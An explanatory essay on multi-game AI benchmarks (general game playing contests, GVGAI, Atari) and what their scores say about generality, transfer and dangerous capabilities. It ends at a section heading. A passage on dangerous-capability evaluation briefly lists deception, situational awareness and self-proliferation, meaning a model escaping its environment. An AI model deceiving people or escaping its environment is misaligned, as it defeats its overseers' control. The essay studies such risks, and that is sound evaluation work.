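# What multi-game benchmarks show about generality, transfer and dangerous capabilities in AI

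## What these benchmarks are and why generality matters for risk

A multi-game benchmark is a test that scores one AI system, or one method for building systems, on many games and combines the results. Researchers have run such tests since 2005, first on board games and later on Atari titles, procedurally generated worlds and commercial video games. They used many games because skill at a single game had proved a poor sign of general ability. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Researchers hope that success across many games shows more general ability. This matters to people who assess the risks of AI, because a system with general ability may be able to do harmful things that nobody trained it to do. The question for them is whether a system that plays many different games well is general in the way that matters for risk.

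### How a game becomes a test

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, define a game as a system of rules with a measurable outcome, in which some outcomes are worth more than others and the player's actions affect the result. They consider games practical for testing machines because most come with a score, many run far faster than real time, and there are games for nearly every human mental skill.

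To a machine, a game is an environment, which is a program that sends observations (the board, the screen), receives actions (a move, a button press) and returns a numerical reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

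A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the player has seen. If the player has to guess how many heads two tossed coins will show, "always guess one" is a policy. It is the best one for fair coins, because one head comes up half the time. With biased coins another guess may be right more often, and the player has to learn this from the results. Reinforcement learning automates this process. The system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. In a video game the policy is usually a neural network, and training can take many millions of trials.

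*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes the environment from the task. One maze can host several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding the traps. The distinction matters when interpreting the number of games in a benchmark, because twenty tasks in one maze probably demand less adaptability than twenty unrelated environments.

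A system practises on training games, while developers reserve held-out games for testing. For a long time, much of the field didn't use held-out games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complained that researchers had for years tested reinforcement learning agents on the data used to train them. Scores from such tests reflect little besides practice. Luo and colleagues describe agents with superhuman scores that fail badly after a small change to their environment.

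### Three meanings of "general"

Lanterns and Ferry are two invented games. In Lanterns, the player walks through a dark maze and must light every lamp before the oil runs out. In Ferry, the player loads crates onto a boat without tipping it over. In this example, three laboratories each report 90 points out of 100 on both games.

Laboratory A wrote one learning algorithm and trained a separate network from scratch on each of two games, Lanterns and Ferry. The network that plays Lanterns cannot play Ferry, but the same algorithm learned both games, so Laboratory A has a general method. Laboratory B trained a single network on both games, and that network can play either on demand, which makes it a general agent. Laboratory C trained its system only on Lanterns, then had it play Ferry, where it scored 90 after twenty minutes. That system is a general learner, meaning it becomes good at an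 unfamiliar game from little experience.

A table of scores would show the same two numbers for all three laboratories. Readers can distinguish the laboratories only if they know what went into training, which press coverage tends to leave out.

The difference matters for risk. Anyone with a general method can apply it to a harmful task if they can build a scored practice environment for that task. A general agent may have many skills, but its developers can at least list what they trained it on. For a general learner, that list is little help in predicting what the system will be able to do next month in a setting the developers never considered.

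How much a general learner has shown also depends on how unfamiliar the new game was. A fresh map in Lanterns is a new level of a known game. For a system that has practised on fifty other small puzzle games, Ferry is a new game of a known kind. Finding a fault in a company's software is a task outside games. Chollet's scale of generalisation is roughly parallel. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a familiar source. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not foresee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met.

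Chollet applies this scale strictly to game tests. CoinRun is a platform game that uses a program to generate its levels, so testers can always produce unseen ones. He counts success on those levels as only local generalisation, because they come from the same source as the old ones. Developers who have the program can also generate as much practice material as they like. Chollet adds that the test games must be new to the developers as well as to the system. If developers know the games in advance, they can build knowledge of them into the software, which makes the system look more adaptable than it is.

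### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system used it for the wrong purpose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the founding statement of the idea. It distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (the ability to escape its local environment and keep itself running elsewhere).

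The severe harms Shevlane and colleagues had in mind would cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Shevlane and colleagues' entry on long-horizon planning comes close to describing a general learner. It covers planning ability that carries over to "novel settings" and does not rely heavily on trial and error. An agent that needed a million attempts at Lanterns would not meet the second condition, even if it now plans its route well.

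Shevlane and colleagues argue, roughly, that developers of general-purpose models do not choose each ability separately; abilities emerge in training, and some are unforeseen. A more capable model does well at a wider range of tasks, so it has more ways to cause harm. But evaluators can test only for the dangers they have thought of, using the techniques they know. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that had always performed considerably better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step, though researchers showed this only after the model had existed for many months. A system that can handle situations nobody planned for is therefore also likely to have abilities that nobody tested.

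A narrow AI system can still be dangerous. For example, a program that only finds software flaws could do a great deal of damage. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks.

Current company rules give general tests a modest role. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. To meet the company's definition of a frontier model, a model must "display significant generality". But Google DeepMind relies mainly on "early warning evaluations" of specific threat scenarios to judge whether a model is near a threshold.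 It uses performance on general capability benchmarks earlier, as one of several signs that a new version has changed enough to need a closer look. If multi-game scores have a role in this process, it would be at that earlier stage, as a reason to start testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Why anyone thought games could measure intelligence

Two theories stand behind the use of many games, and they pull in different directions.

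Legg and Hutter surveyed the definitions of psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

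Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. Its expected reward is very high in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions tended to bring reward after each observation, because that program gets some reward in almost every environment.

Nobody can run this test as it stands, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues proposed a workable substitute that uses only games. They write each game in a special description language and measure its complexity by the length of that description plus a penalty for computing time. A tester then draws games at random, with simple ones more likely, and gives the agent a fixed amount of time, part of which it may use to learn before its score counts.

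*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent proposal, which is to test machines on all the games that people could design and enjoy, and to compare them with human players who have had the same amount of playing time. The paper argues that people make games as small-scale versions of real activities, so a player who excels at all of them has the abilities that human life demands.

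That argument is sound for people, but Chollet explains why it may fail for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with general abilities, such as planning and memory, that are also useful for other things. A machine can reach the same skill without such abilities because developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge of the task or by adding large amounts of training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on record and repeats the action stored there. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game without understanding anything. A real example is OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways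 to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Tasks that differ more from the system's preparation count for more. Laboratory B's network might have a high average score across games but do poorly on this measure if it needed a century of simulated practice for each one. Chollet also argues that a suite of many tasks still tests skills, not intelligence, if developers know the tasks in advance.

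His own benchmark, ARC, consists of small abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to prepare for. Its latest successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses games with unstated rules and goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and say that intelligence is the wrong target. The concept has no stable definition, they argue, and tests of it predict little: language models' scores on ARC did not line up with their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, or with results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. They would measure generality directly, as expected performance across a distribution of tasks, and leave open whether some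 inner trait called intelligence produces it. (They also take up a numerical measure of generality, based on how success falls off as tasks get harder.)

For risk assessment this is mostly an improvement, because an evaluator can ask how many things a model can do without first settling whether it is intelligent. The mismatch with LMArena is limited evidence, since popularity with voters is a poor standard of competence. Generality in the proposal's sense also need not include the ability to learn new tasks. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who prepares for only two of the sports gets a robot that fails at polo, while the one who aims at generality trains a robot on all three and succeeds. That robot is a general agent, but it had practised polo, so the example gives no reason to expect it to pick up a fourth sport.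 Someone also has to choose the distribution of tasks, and an average over what people ordinarily ask of chatbots could stay flat while skill at hacking doubled.

### From a score to a risk

Concluding that a system may be dangerous because it scores well on many games requires three inferences, and any one of them can fail even if the other two hold.

A model can get a high combined score without being competent at most of the games, because an average can mask very uneven results. Ying and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 100 games and gave the best one an overall score of 8.5 percent of the human median. Few results on individual games were close to that figure. The models scored below 1 percent of the human median on 30 to 40 percent of the games and 10 to 30 percent on most of the rest, and they could beat the median player on a handful of easy games. Newer models may do better,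 but results can be just as uneven behind a higher average.

Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Someone who infers transfer from breadth expects a system that has learned to play many games well to be better, as a result, at new games or at work outside games. Transfer can also be negative. Luo and colleagues describe interference, in which training on one task degrades performance on another because the two tasks change the network in conflicting ways.

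Transfer poses a risk only if the abilities that carry over could do severe harm and carry over strongly enough to matter. Better planning against an opponent who hides information might be a concern, but better navigation in an unfamiliar maze is not, even though it is real transfer.

Game scores could also indicate risk without transfer. They could rise together with hacking skill because larger models with more training are better at both, even if neither causes the other. That correlation could be enough for an evaluator who only wants an early warning. But it would stop being reliable once a developer trained a model specifically on games, because the game score would then rise whether or not other abilities improved.

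## General game playing competitions

The organisers of general game playing competitions kept the test games secret until play began, so developers could not prepare their systems for them. The best-known contest started at Stanford University in 2005 and ran every year until 2016.

*The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes an annual contest that drew ten to fifteen programs each year. The programs first played a mix of puzzles, two-player games and games for several players, and the best eight went on to a knockout round of two-player matches. The organisers often varied familiar games, for example by putting checkers on a cylindrical board or running nine games of tic-tac-toe in parallel. Every game had a finite number of positions, and none used dice or hidden cards.

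### How a program receives the rules

At the start of a match, a server sends each program the rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), a notation based on formal logic. It also sends the program's role, the time until the first move and the time allowed for each move after that.

Take a game with five stones in a pile. Two players take turns to remove one or two stones, and whoever takes the last one wins. These are the main lines of a description:

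```
role(white)
role(black)
init(pile(5))
init(turn(white))
legal(P, take(N)) <= true(turn(P)) & true(pile(S)) & minus(S, N, R)
next(pile(R)) <= does(P, take(N)) & true(pile(S)) & minus(S, N, R)
terminal <= true(pile(0))
goal(P, 100) <= role(P) & true(pile(0)) & ~true(turn(P))
```

Capital letters are variables, "<=" means "if" and "~" means "not". The fifth line lets player P take N stones if it is P's turn and the pile is large enough. The sixth gives the size of the pile after the move. The last awards 100 points to the player who took the last stone, identified as the one who is not due to move when the pile is empty. A list of facts such as minus(5, 2, 3) supplies the arithmetic, and a few more lines would pass the turn and give the loser 0 points.

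Words such as "legal", "next" and "goal" have the same meaning in every game, but a program could play just as well if the author replaced "pile" and "take" with nonsense words. Logical rules also keep descriptions short. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, too many to list, but a few hundred lines of GDL can define the game.

### Playing an unknown game by simulation

The first entrants relied on rules of thumb that seemed likely to help in most games, such as keeping many moves available or leaving the opponent few. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, played practice games before the first move to decide how much weight to give each one. This method failed in the 2006 final, which used a variant of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent, and the best way it could find to do that was to give away its own pieces.

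Monte Carlo tree search replaced most of this guesswork. The program estimates how good a move is by simulating many games that begin with it. In the stones game, it can try each opening move, finish the game with random moves for both sides and record the winner. Taking two stones wins about 75 percent of these games, and taking one wins about 37.5 percent. Taking two is the right move because it leaves three stones, and the program can then take whatever the opponent leaves.

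The random figure of 75 percent is too low for a move that always wins, because the simulated player sometimes blunders afterwards. To correct this, the program builds a tree of the positions it has visited and uses the results so far to choose moves within that tree. A common version picks the move with the highest value of

average result + C · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, while the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried. The program chooses the opponent's moves in the same way, from the opponent's point of view. As simulations accumulate, both simulated players improve. The estimate for taking two stones rises towards 100 percent, and the estimate for taking one falls towards zero.

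The procedure requires only the legal moves, the result of each move, when the game ends and who has won. GDL supplies all of these, so the procedure isn't limited to games played with stones. Genesereth and Björnsson call its effect on the competition dramatic. CadiaPlayer, which used the technique, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, when it also beat a human opponent in a demonstration match. By 2013 almost every general game playing program used some version of the technique.

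The technique can miss structure that would simplify a game. If a game consists of two unrelated games side by side, with ten possible moves in each, a program that doesn't detect this has to consider 100 combinations per turn instead of two sets of ten. Researchers had published methods for detecting such structure, but as of 2013 nobody had used them effectively in the competition.

### Video games without a rulebook

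The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began in 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), written by the competition's organisers, reviews its first five years. The organisers had seen entrants in a long-running car-racing contest produce faster drivers by adding more and more engineering specific to that game. To make such engineering impossible, they tested the entries in each edition of GVGAI on a new set of games.

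The games are simple and two-dimensional, in the style of old arcade games, and by 2018 there were 120 for single players. Designers write them in the Video Game Description Language, but the competing programs, known as controllers, do not have access to the descriptions. A controller receives the score, its own position, the positions of other objects (each with a type number) and a list of available actions. It has to work out whether objects of type 7, for example, are treasure or monsters.

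In the planning track, which attracted most of the entries, controllers also have a forward model. This is a simulator that copies the current state of the game, applies an action and returns a possible next state. Controllers can therefore use Monte Carlo tree search even though the rules are hidden. A controller has 40 milliseconds for each move, and the organisers disqualify it if it takes more than 50. The learning track has no forward model, so agents have to improve by playing.

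Even with a simulator, the best controllers rarely won more than about half the time on a competition's games. Across the full collection of more than a hundred single-player games, variants of Monte Carlo tree search and of its main rival, which evolves sequences of actions by mutation and selection, struggled to win more than 25 percent of the time. Different controllers were best at different games. Entrants earned points for their rank within each game (25 for first place, 18 for second and so on), so one could win the competition without being best at every game.

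Lack of computing time explains only part of this. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times the usual amount of computation. Performance rose only marginally, mostly because the program lost less often rather than won more.

The most successful controller, YOLOBOT, won four of the eight single-player planning contests between 2014 and 2018. It used one kind of search for games without randomness and Monte Carlo tree search for the rest. Some of its breadth therefore came from its designers, who had worked out in advance that these two classes of game need different treatment. YOLOBOT also depended on an accurate simulator. In one study, when researchers made the simulator unreliable or had the game sometimes discard an agent's chosen move, YOLOBOT performed very badly, and the simple sample programs that came with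 the competition software rose to the top of the rankings. The rankings also changed a good deal when other researchers altered games to lure agents away from the best strategy.

### The learning track and its held-out levels

For most of its history, the learning track was a narrower test than the planning track. From 2018, the organisers published the three games in advance with two training levels each and kept three other levels of each game secret, so entrants had to handle new levels but not new games.

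The programs mostly failed. Only two entered in 2018, and both finished ahead of a program that pressed buttons at random, though the random program scored higher on several levels. The organisers also ran some standard learning algorithms for comparison. One, a deep Q-network (DQN), scored 61.5 on a held-out level of the first game, more than a planning program that had access to the simulator, but that level was very similar to one the DQN had trained on. On the game's other two held-out levels, it scored −1 and 0.3.

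*Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the later editions. In the two 2019 contests, a program that chose its moves at random came second in one and first in the other. The entry with the most wins that year won 20 of 180 attempts. In 2020 the organisers made the task easier by building the secret levels out of the training levels, either changing some tiles or joining halves of two maps. Five programs entered, and four finished below the random one. The fifth, which used Hu and colleagues' own method, came first with 10 wins out of 180. Nobody entered in 2021.

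Weak entries to a small contest might reflect the entrants' skill more than the limits of reinforcement learning. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, ran a more careful test. They trained three versions of a standard algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), on one or two levels of each of four GVGAI games, for 50 million frames per run. They then tested the trained agents on all five levels of each game without further training. The table gives results for the basic version, with the pair of training levels that worked best in Zelda and Seaquest.

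| Game | Wins on the two training levels | Wins on the three held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Missile Command | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Zelda | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

In Aliens the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training levels and on held-out levels, is about 89 percentage points. The one apparent success in Missile Command is on a level with more cities than missiles, where the player cannot lose. Balla and colleagues think the agents had memorised a path. Missile Command has no randomness, so a sequence of moves that works once will always work on that level, and probably nowhere else.

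Seaquest is the exception. Fish and divers appear at random, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence, and to win it only has to avoid the fish and replenish its oxygen. However, the perfect score excludes one of the three training runs, in which the agent failed to learn. With a different pair of training levels, the same algorithm won only 70, 15 and 10 percent of the time on the held-out levels.

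Hu and colleagues found an even starker case in WaterPuzzle, a maze in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. One agent won all 20 attempts on each of the two training levels and none on the three held-out levels. One held-out level differed from a training level only in a single tile and the player's starting position. A planning program with access to the simulator won 10 of 20 attempts on that level and all 20 on each of the other two held-out levels.

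Changing how the screen was presented to agents improved results in some games. Hu and colleagues gave their agents a view of the whole map and another of the few tiles around the player, reasoning that the immediate surroundings change less from level to level. In GoldDigger, a treasure-collecting game, the two views and a simpler image encoding raised one algorithm's average score on a held-out level from 7 to 128, compared with 2 for random play and 193 for the best planner. Learning agents could therefore transfer some of what they had learned to a new level, but they still hardly ever won.

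### Measuring generality separately from skill

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, looked for a way to measure the uneven performance that an average win rate can hide. They collected results for about 40 techniques on 49 Atari console games. They also collected results for the 23 controllers in GVGAI's 2015 competition, which used another 49 games with five levels each. The Atari techniques all learned from play, while the GVGAI controllers had access to the simulator.

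Their starting point was item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It treats each game as an exam question and each program as a candidate. The chance that a program succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the program's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the game separates strong programs from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. A program whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds 88 percent of the time when discrimination is 1, but only 60 percent of the time when it is 0.2. When discrimination is negative, abler programs do worse.

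Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and discriminations beforehand, so software estimates them all from the table of results. It starts with provisional values for the abilities, finds the difficulties and discriminations that best fit them, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats. A program succeeded on an Atari game if it at least matched a human reference score, and on a GVGAI level if it won at least as often as it lost. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to drop every game on which all the programs had the same outcome, including seven Atari games where no technique reached the human score. That left 41 Atari games and 154 GVGAI levels.

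Discrimination was negative for 4 of the 41 Atari games and 6 of the 154 GVGAI levels. Tennis, for example, ranked as the hardest Atari game but had a discrimination of −0.13. This may be because a player who never serves avoids a heavy defeat, so a crude program can do better than one that tries to play. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn against automatically removing such games from a benchmark. The game may be flawed, but it may also be unlike the rest of the set, or the supposedly able programs may not be very general. If the game is just unusual, adding more games like it could improve the test.

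Their new measure is generality. They point out that an ordinary pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. One that could multiply only even numbers would not be. Both fail at some problems, but the first fails only at the harder ones. A general program, in this sense, succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. The formula is

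γ = 1 / Σ σₕ²

Here σₕ² is the variance of a program's scores on games of difficulty h, and the sum runs over all levels of difficulty.

Suppose two programs each play two easy games and two hard ones, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first wins both easy games and loses both hard ones. Its scores do not vary within either group, so both variances are zero and its generality is infinite. The second wins one easy game and one hard one. Its variance is 0.25 in each group, the sum is 0.5, and its generality is 2. Both programs average 0.5 with a variance of 0.25 over all four games, so only the variances within each difficulty level distinguish them.

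A program that loses every game or wins every game also has infinite generality, because its scores never vary. Generality therefore means little unless one knows the program's ability. The formula would even give an infinite value to a program that won both hard games and lost both easy ones. Such a program is not general in the usual sense, but it would be rare when difficulty is estimated from what most programs can do.

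Among the GVGAI controllers, AIJim, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, was highly general. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo connect this result with the technique's good record in several related fields. NovTea, which had medium to low generality, used a planning method that discards situations too similar to ones already seen, with adjustments specifically to beat tree search in GVGAI. On Atari, a variant of DQN called DDQN Rank scored high on generality. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known and are based on a few programs.

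Across all the programs, ability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for GVGAI. The proxy for generality was how steeply a program went from success to failure as difficulty increased. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found this reassuring, since it suggests that researchers had not achieved higher scores by sacrificing generality. But generality did not appear to increase with ability either. Because researchers normally trained the Atari techniques afresh for each game, the Atari result describes how evenly a learning method worked across separate training runs, not how general any single trained agent was.

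The estimates are also rough, because 41 Atari games were only enough to divide difficulty into about four bands. Difficulty depends on which programs are in the sample, so adding a competitor can change a program's estimated generality even if the program stays the same.

The idea is still useful for judging risk. If a model is general in this sense, it is unlikely to succeed at tasks much harder than those where it starts to fail, so evaluators can learn a lot by finding that level of difficulty. If the model is not general, failure on easy hacking exercises would be weak evidence that it could not manage a hard one.

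### What the winning programs could do

The successful programs in both competitions used general search methods and had to be given the rules or a simulator. YOLOBOT depended heavily on this. When its developers entered another version in GVGAI's learning track, they had to replace the forward model with their own model of what happens when objects collide, and both the model and the program performed poorly. Such search could in principle be used for harm wherever someone can build an accurate simulator, but an attacker usually cannot copy a company's network and rewind it after each mistake.

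Practice at one game also didn't make these programs better at the next. Tree search collects statistics during a match and starts again in a new game. As far as Perez-Liebana and colleagues knew in 2018, none of the best planning controllers used long-term learning, although the winner of the two-player championship had tuned some settings on the public games. In the clearest case of transfer, a separate experiment on 30 GVGAI games, researchers used what a program had learned about how objects behave in one game to help it predict another. The program's predictions became more accurate and it explored better, but these were all small arcade games written in the same language.

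Genesereth and Björnsson acknowledged in 2013 that the technology had not found widespread use outside general game playing. One of the future challenges they set was a contest in which programs would have to work out the rules from examples of play.

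## Atari games, one at a time

Atari research took up part of that challenge with programs that received no rules and usually no simulator, and had to learn from the screen and the score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives a picture of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick-and-button actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The emulator can run up to 100 times faster than a person plays, which makes very long training practical.

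Bellemare and colleagues chose these games because they are varied, people find them interesting, and outside companies wrote them. Researchers who invent their own tests can unintentionally shape them to suit a favourite method.

### A new agent for every game

Researchers usually use one learning algorithm to train a new neural network for each game, then score it on that game. Training commonly lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of non-stop play, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues noted in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

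The deep Q-network (DQN), which later did so unevenly on GVGAI's held-out levels, made its name on Atari in 2015. It takes in the last few frames and estimates, for each action, how many points will follow, with later points counting slightly less. Suppose it estimates 5 for moving left. It moves left, gains 1 point, and estimates that the best action in the new situation is worth 6. If each step of delay reduces a point's value by 1 percent, a better estimate for moving left is

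r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) = 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94

where r is the reward, γ is the discount and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the new situation s′. Training then shifts the network's estimate from 5 towards 6.94, and millions of such corrections produce a player. Machado and colleagues call DQN the first algorithm to achieve human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) added the tree search that had worked well in general game playing. Its system, MuZero, had no simulator to search with, so it learned a model that predicts only what the search needs (the reward, the value of the resulting situation and the moves worth considering) rather than the next picture. After 20 billion frames per game, MuZero reached a median of 2,041 percent and a mean of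 4,999 percent of the human reference score across 57 games.

It still fell short of that reference on six games. Strong algorithms of the time often learned nothing on the games they failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so it is hard to tell which early mistakes added time.

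*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) tackled both problems. The agent receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. For each game it learns 32 policies. These range from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and they differ in how far ahead they look. A controller more often uses the policies that have recently earned the most points. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games.

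Agent57 needed an enormous amount of training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 3,100 on the game Alien after a billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion, which is more than 47 years of continuous play. Its successor, MEME, scored about 84,000 after a billion frames.

"Superhuman on Atari" therefore meant that one learning procedure could produce 57 specialists, each better than a human reference at the one game it had trained on. This is a general method, like Laboratory A's. Agent57 used a separate network for each game, and the one that had learned Alien was no use for Pong. Other researchers did train single networks on many Atari games. The human standard was also not especially high, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what people can achieve.

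### What the averages hide

Atari games use very different scoring scales, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent that plays no better than random scores 0, and one that matches the human reference scores 100. Researchers then average the scores across games, and the type of average they choose can affect the combined score more than how well the agent plays. Here are invented results for one method on five games.

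| Game | Random play | Human | Agent | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 240 | 35 |
| C | 50 | 250 | 170 | 60 |
| D | 0 | 30 | 27 | 90 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 410 | 4,000 |

The agent is worse than the human on four of the five games, yet its mean score is 841, which could be read as playing at eight times the human level. Game E accounts for nearly all of the mean, partly because the human scored only 10 points more than random play there, so every further 10 points the agent scores adds 100 to its normalised score for that game. If the agent's score on E rose to 810, the mean would rise to 1,641 with no improvement on the other games.

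The median, 60, is a fairer summary here, but it would still be 60 if the agent stopped learning games A and B altogether. MuZero's median of 2,041 likewise doesn't reflect its six failures. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also counted the games on which an algorithm beat the human reference.

In Bellemare and colleagues' first results, one of five learning methods looked much better than the rest on mean score, entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon. They recommended also plotting, for each score, the share of games on which a method reaches it, which shows failures as well as successes.

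### Memorised moves

The original emulator had no randomness, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses, as agents apparently did in GVGAI's Missile Command.

Machado and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally taking a random action to search for something better. In an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In the new tests, it scored 6,909 on Asterix to DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 on Space Invaders to DQN's 673.

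They then introduced "sticky actions". At every time step, the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A person would hardly notice, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. The Brute's scores fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders. DQN lost at most about 11 percent of its score on any of the five games tested, and did slightly better on two of them.

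DQN was therefore responding to the screen rather than replaying a script. Sticky actions became a standard precaution, but they test only whether an agent can cope with small disturbances in the game it has practised, not which parts of the screen it responds to.

### Changing the game after training

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested A3C on altered layouts of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. A3C, a close relative of the A2C algorithm from the GVGAI experiments, had trained only on the standard layout. With the paddle a few pixels higher, it averaged 0.6 points. The paper's own system, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects, averaged 41.4. With added information about the objects on the screen, A3C scored 11.1.

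These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard layout, so nobody can calculate how far it fell. They also trained A3C for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual amount. Risi and Preuss (2020) go further in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond*, claiming that an agent with expert skill at Breakout fails completely if the paddle's size or position changes slightly. Kansky and colleagues' experiment cannot establish that, because their agent may never have become an expert.

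In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling ran a better-controlled test. Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes that players could select with switches on the console. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games and tested it on nine other versions. For comparison, they trained new agents directly on each of those versions.

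In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode. In a mode where the only change is that some cars speed up and slow down, it scored 15.8, about half the score of an agent trained on that mode. In another mode, with buses and with more and faster traffic, it scored 0.2. A policy of going up while avoiding vehicles would have worked in all three modes. In a Space Invaders mode where the only change is that the player's shields move, DQN scored 259, while an agent trained on that mode scored 754.

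Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent on the three other modes during training. In two of them, its scores rose, then fell as it continued to adapt to the default mode. The agent had learned something general about crossing roads and then lost it with further training.

The researchers repeated the training with two standard precautions against overfitting, one that randomly switches off parts of the network and one that penalises large weights. The score in the mode with buses rose from 0.2 to 5.8. The benefit was bigger when they trained this network for another 50 million frames in the new mode. It then scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for an agent that had spent 100 million frames on that mode alone. This is real transfer between versions of a game, but it did not occur in every case. In one mode of the maze game Hero, an agent that started from the already trained network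 scored 211, compared with 326 for an agent that started from scratch.

One objection applies to much of this evidence. Faster traffic makes Freeway harder, and people might do worse too.

### Making the games easier

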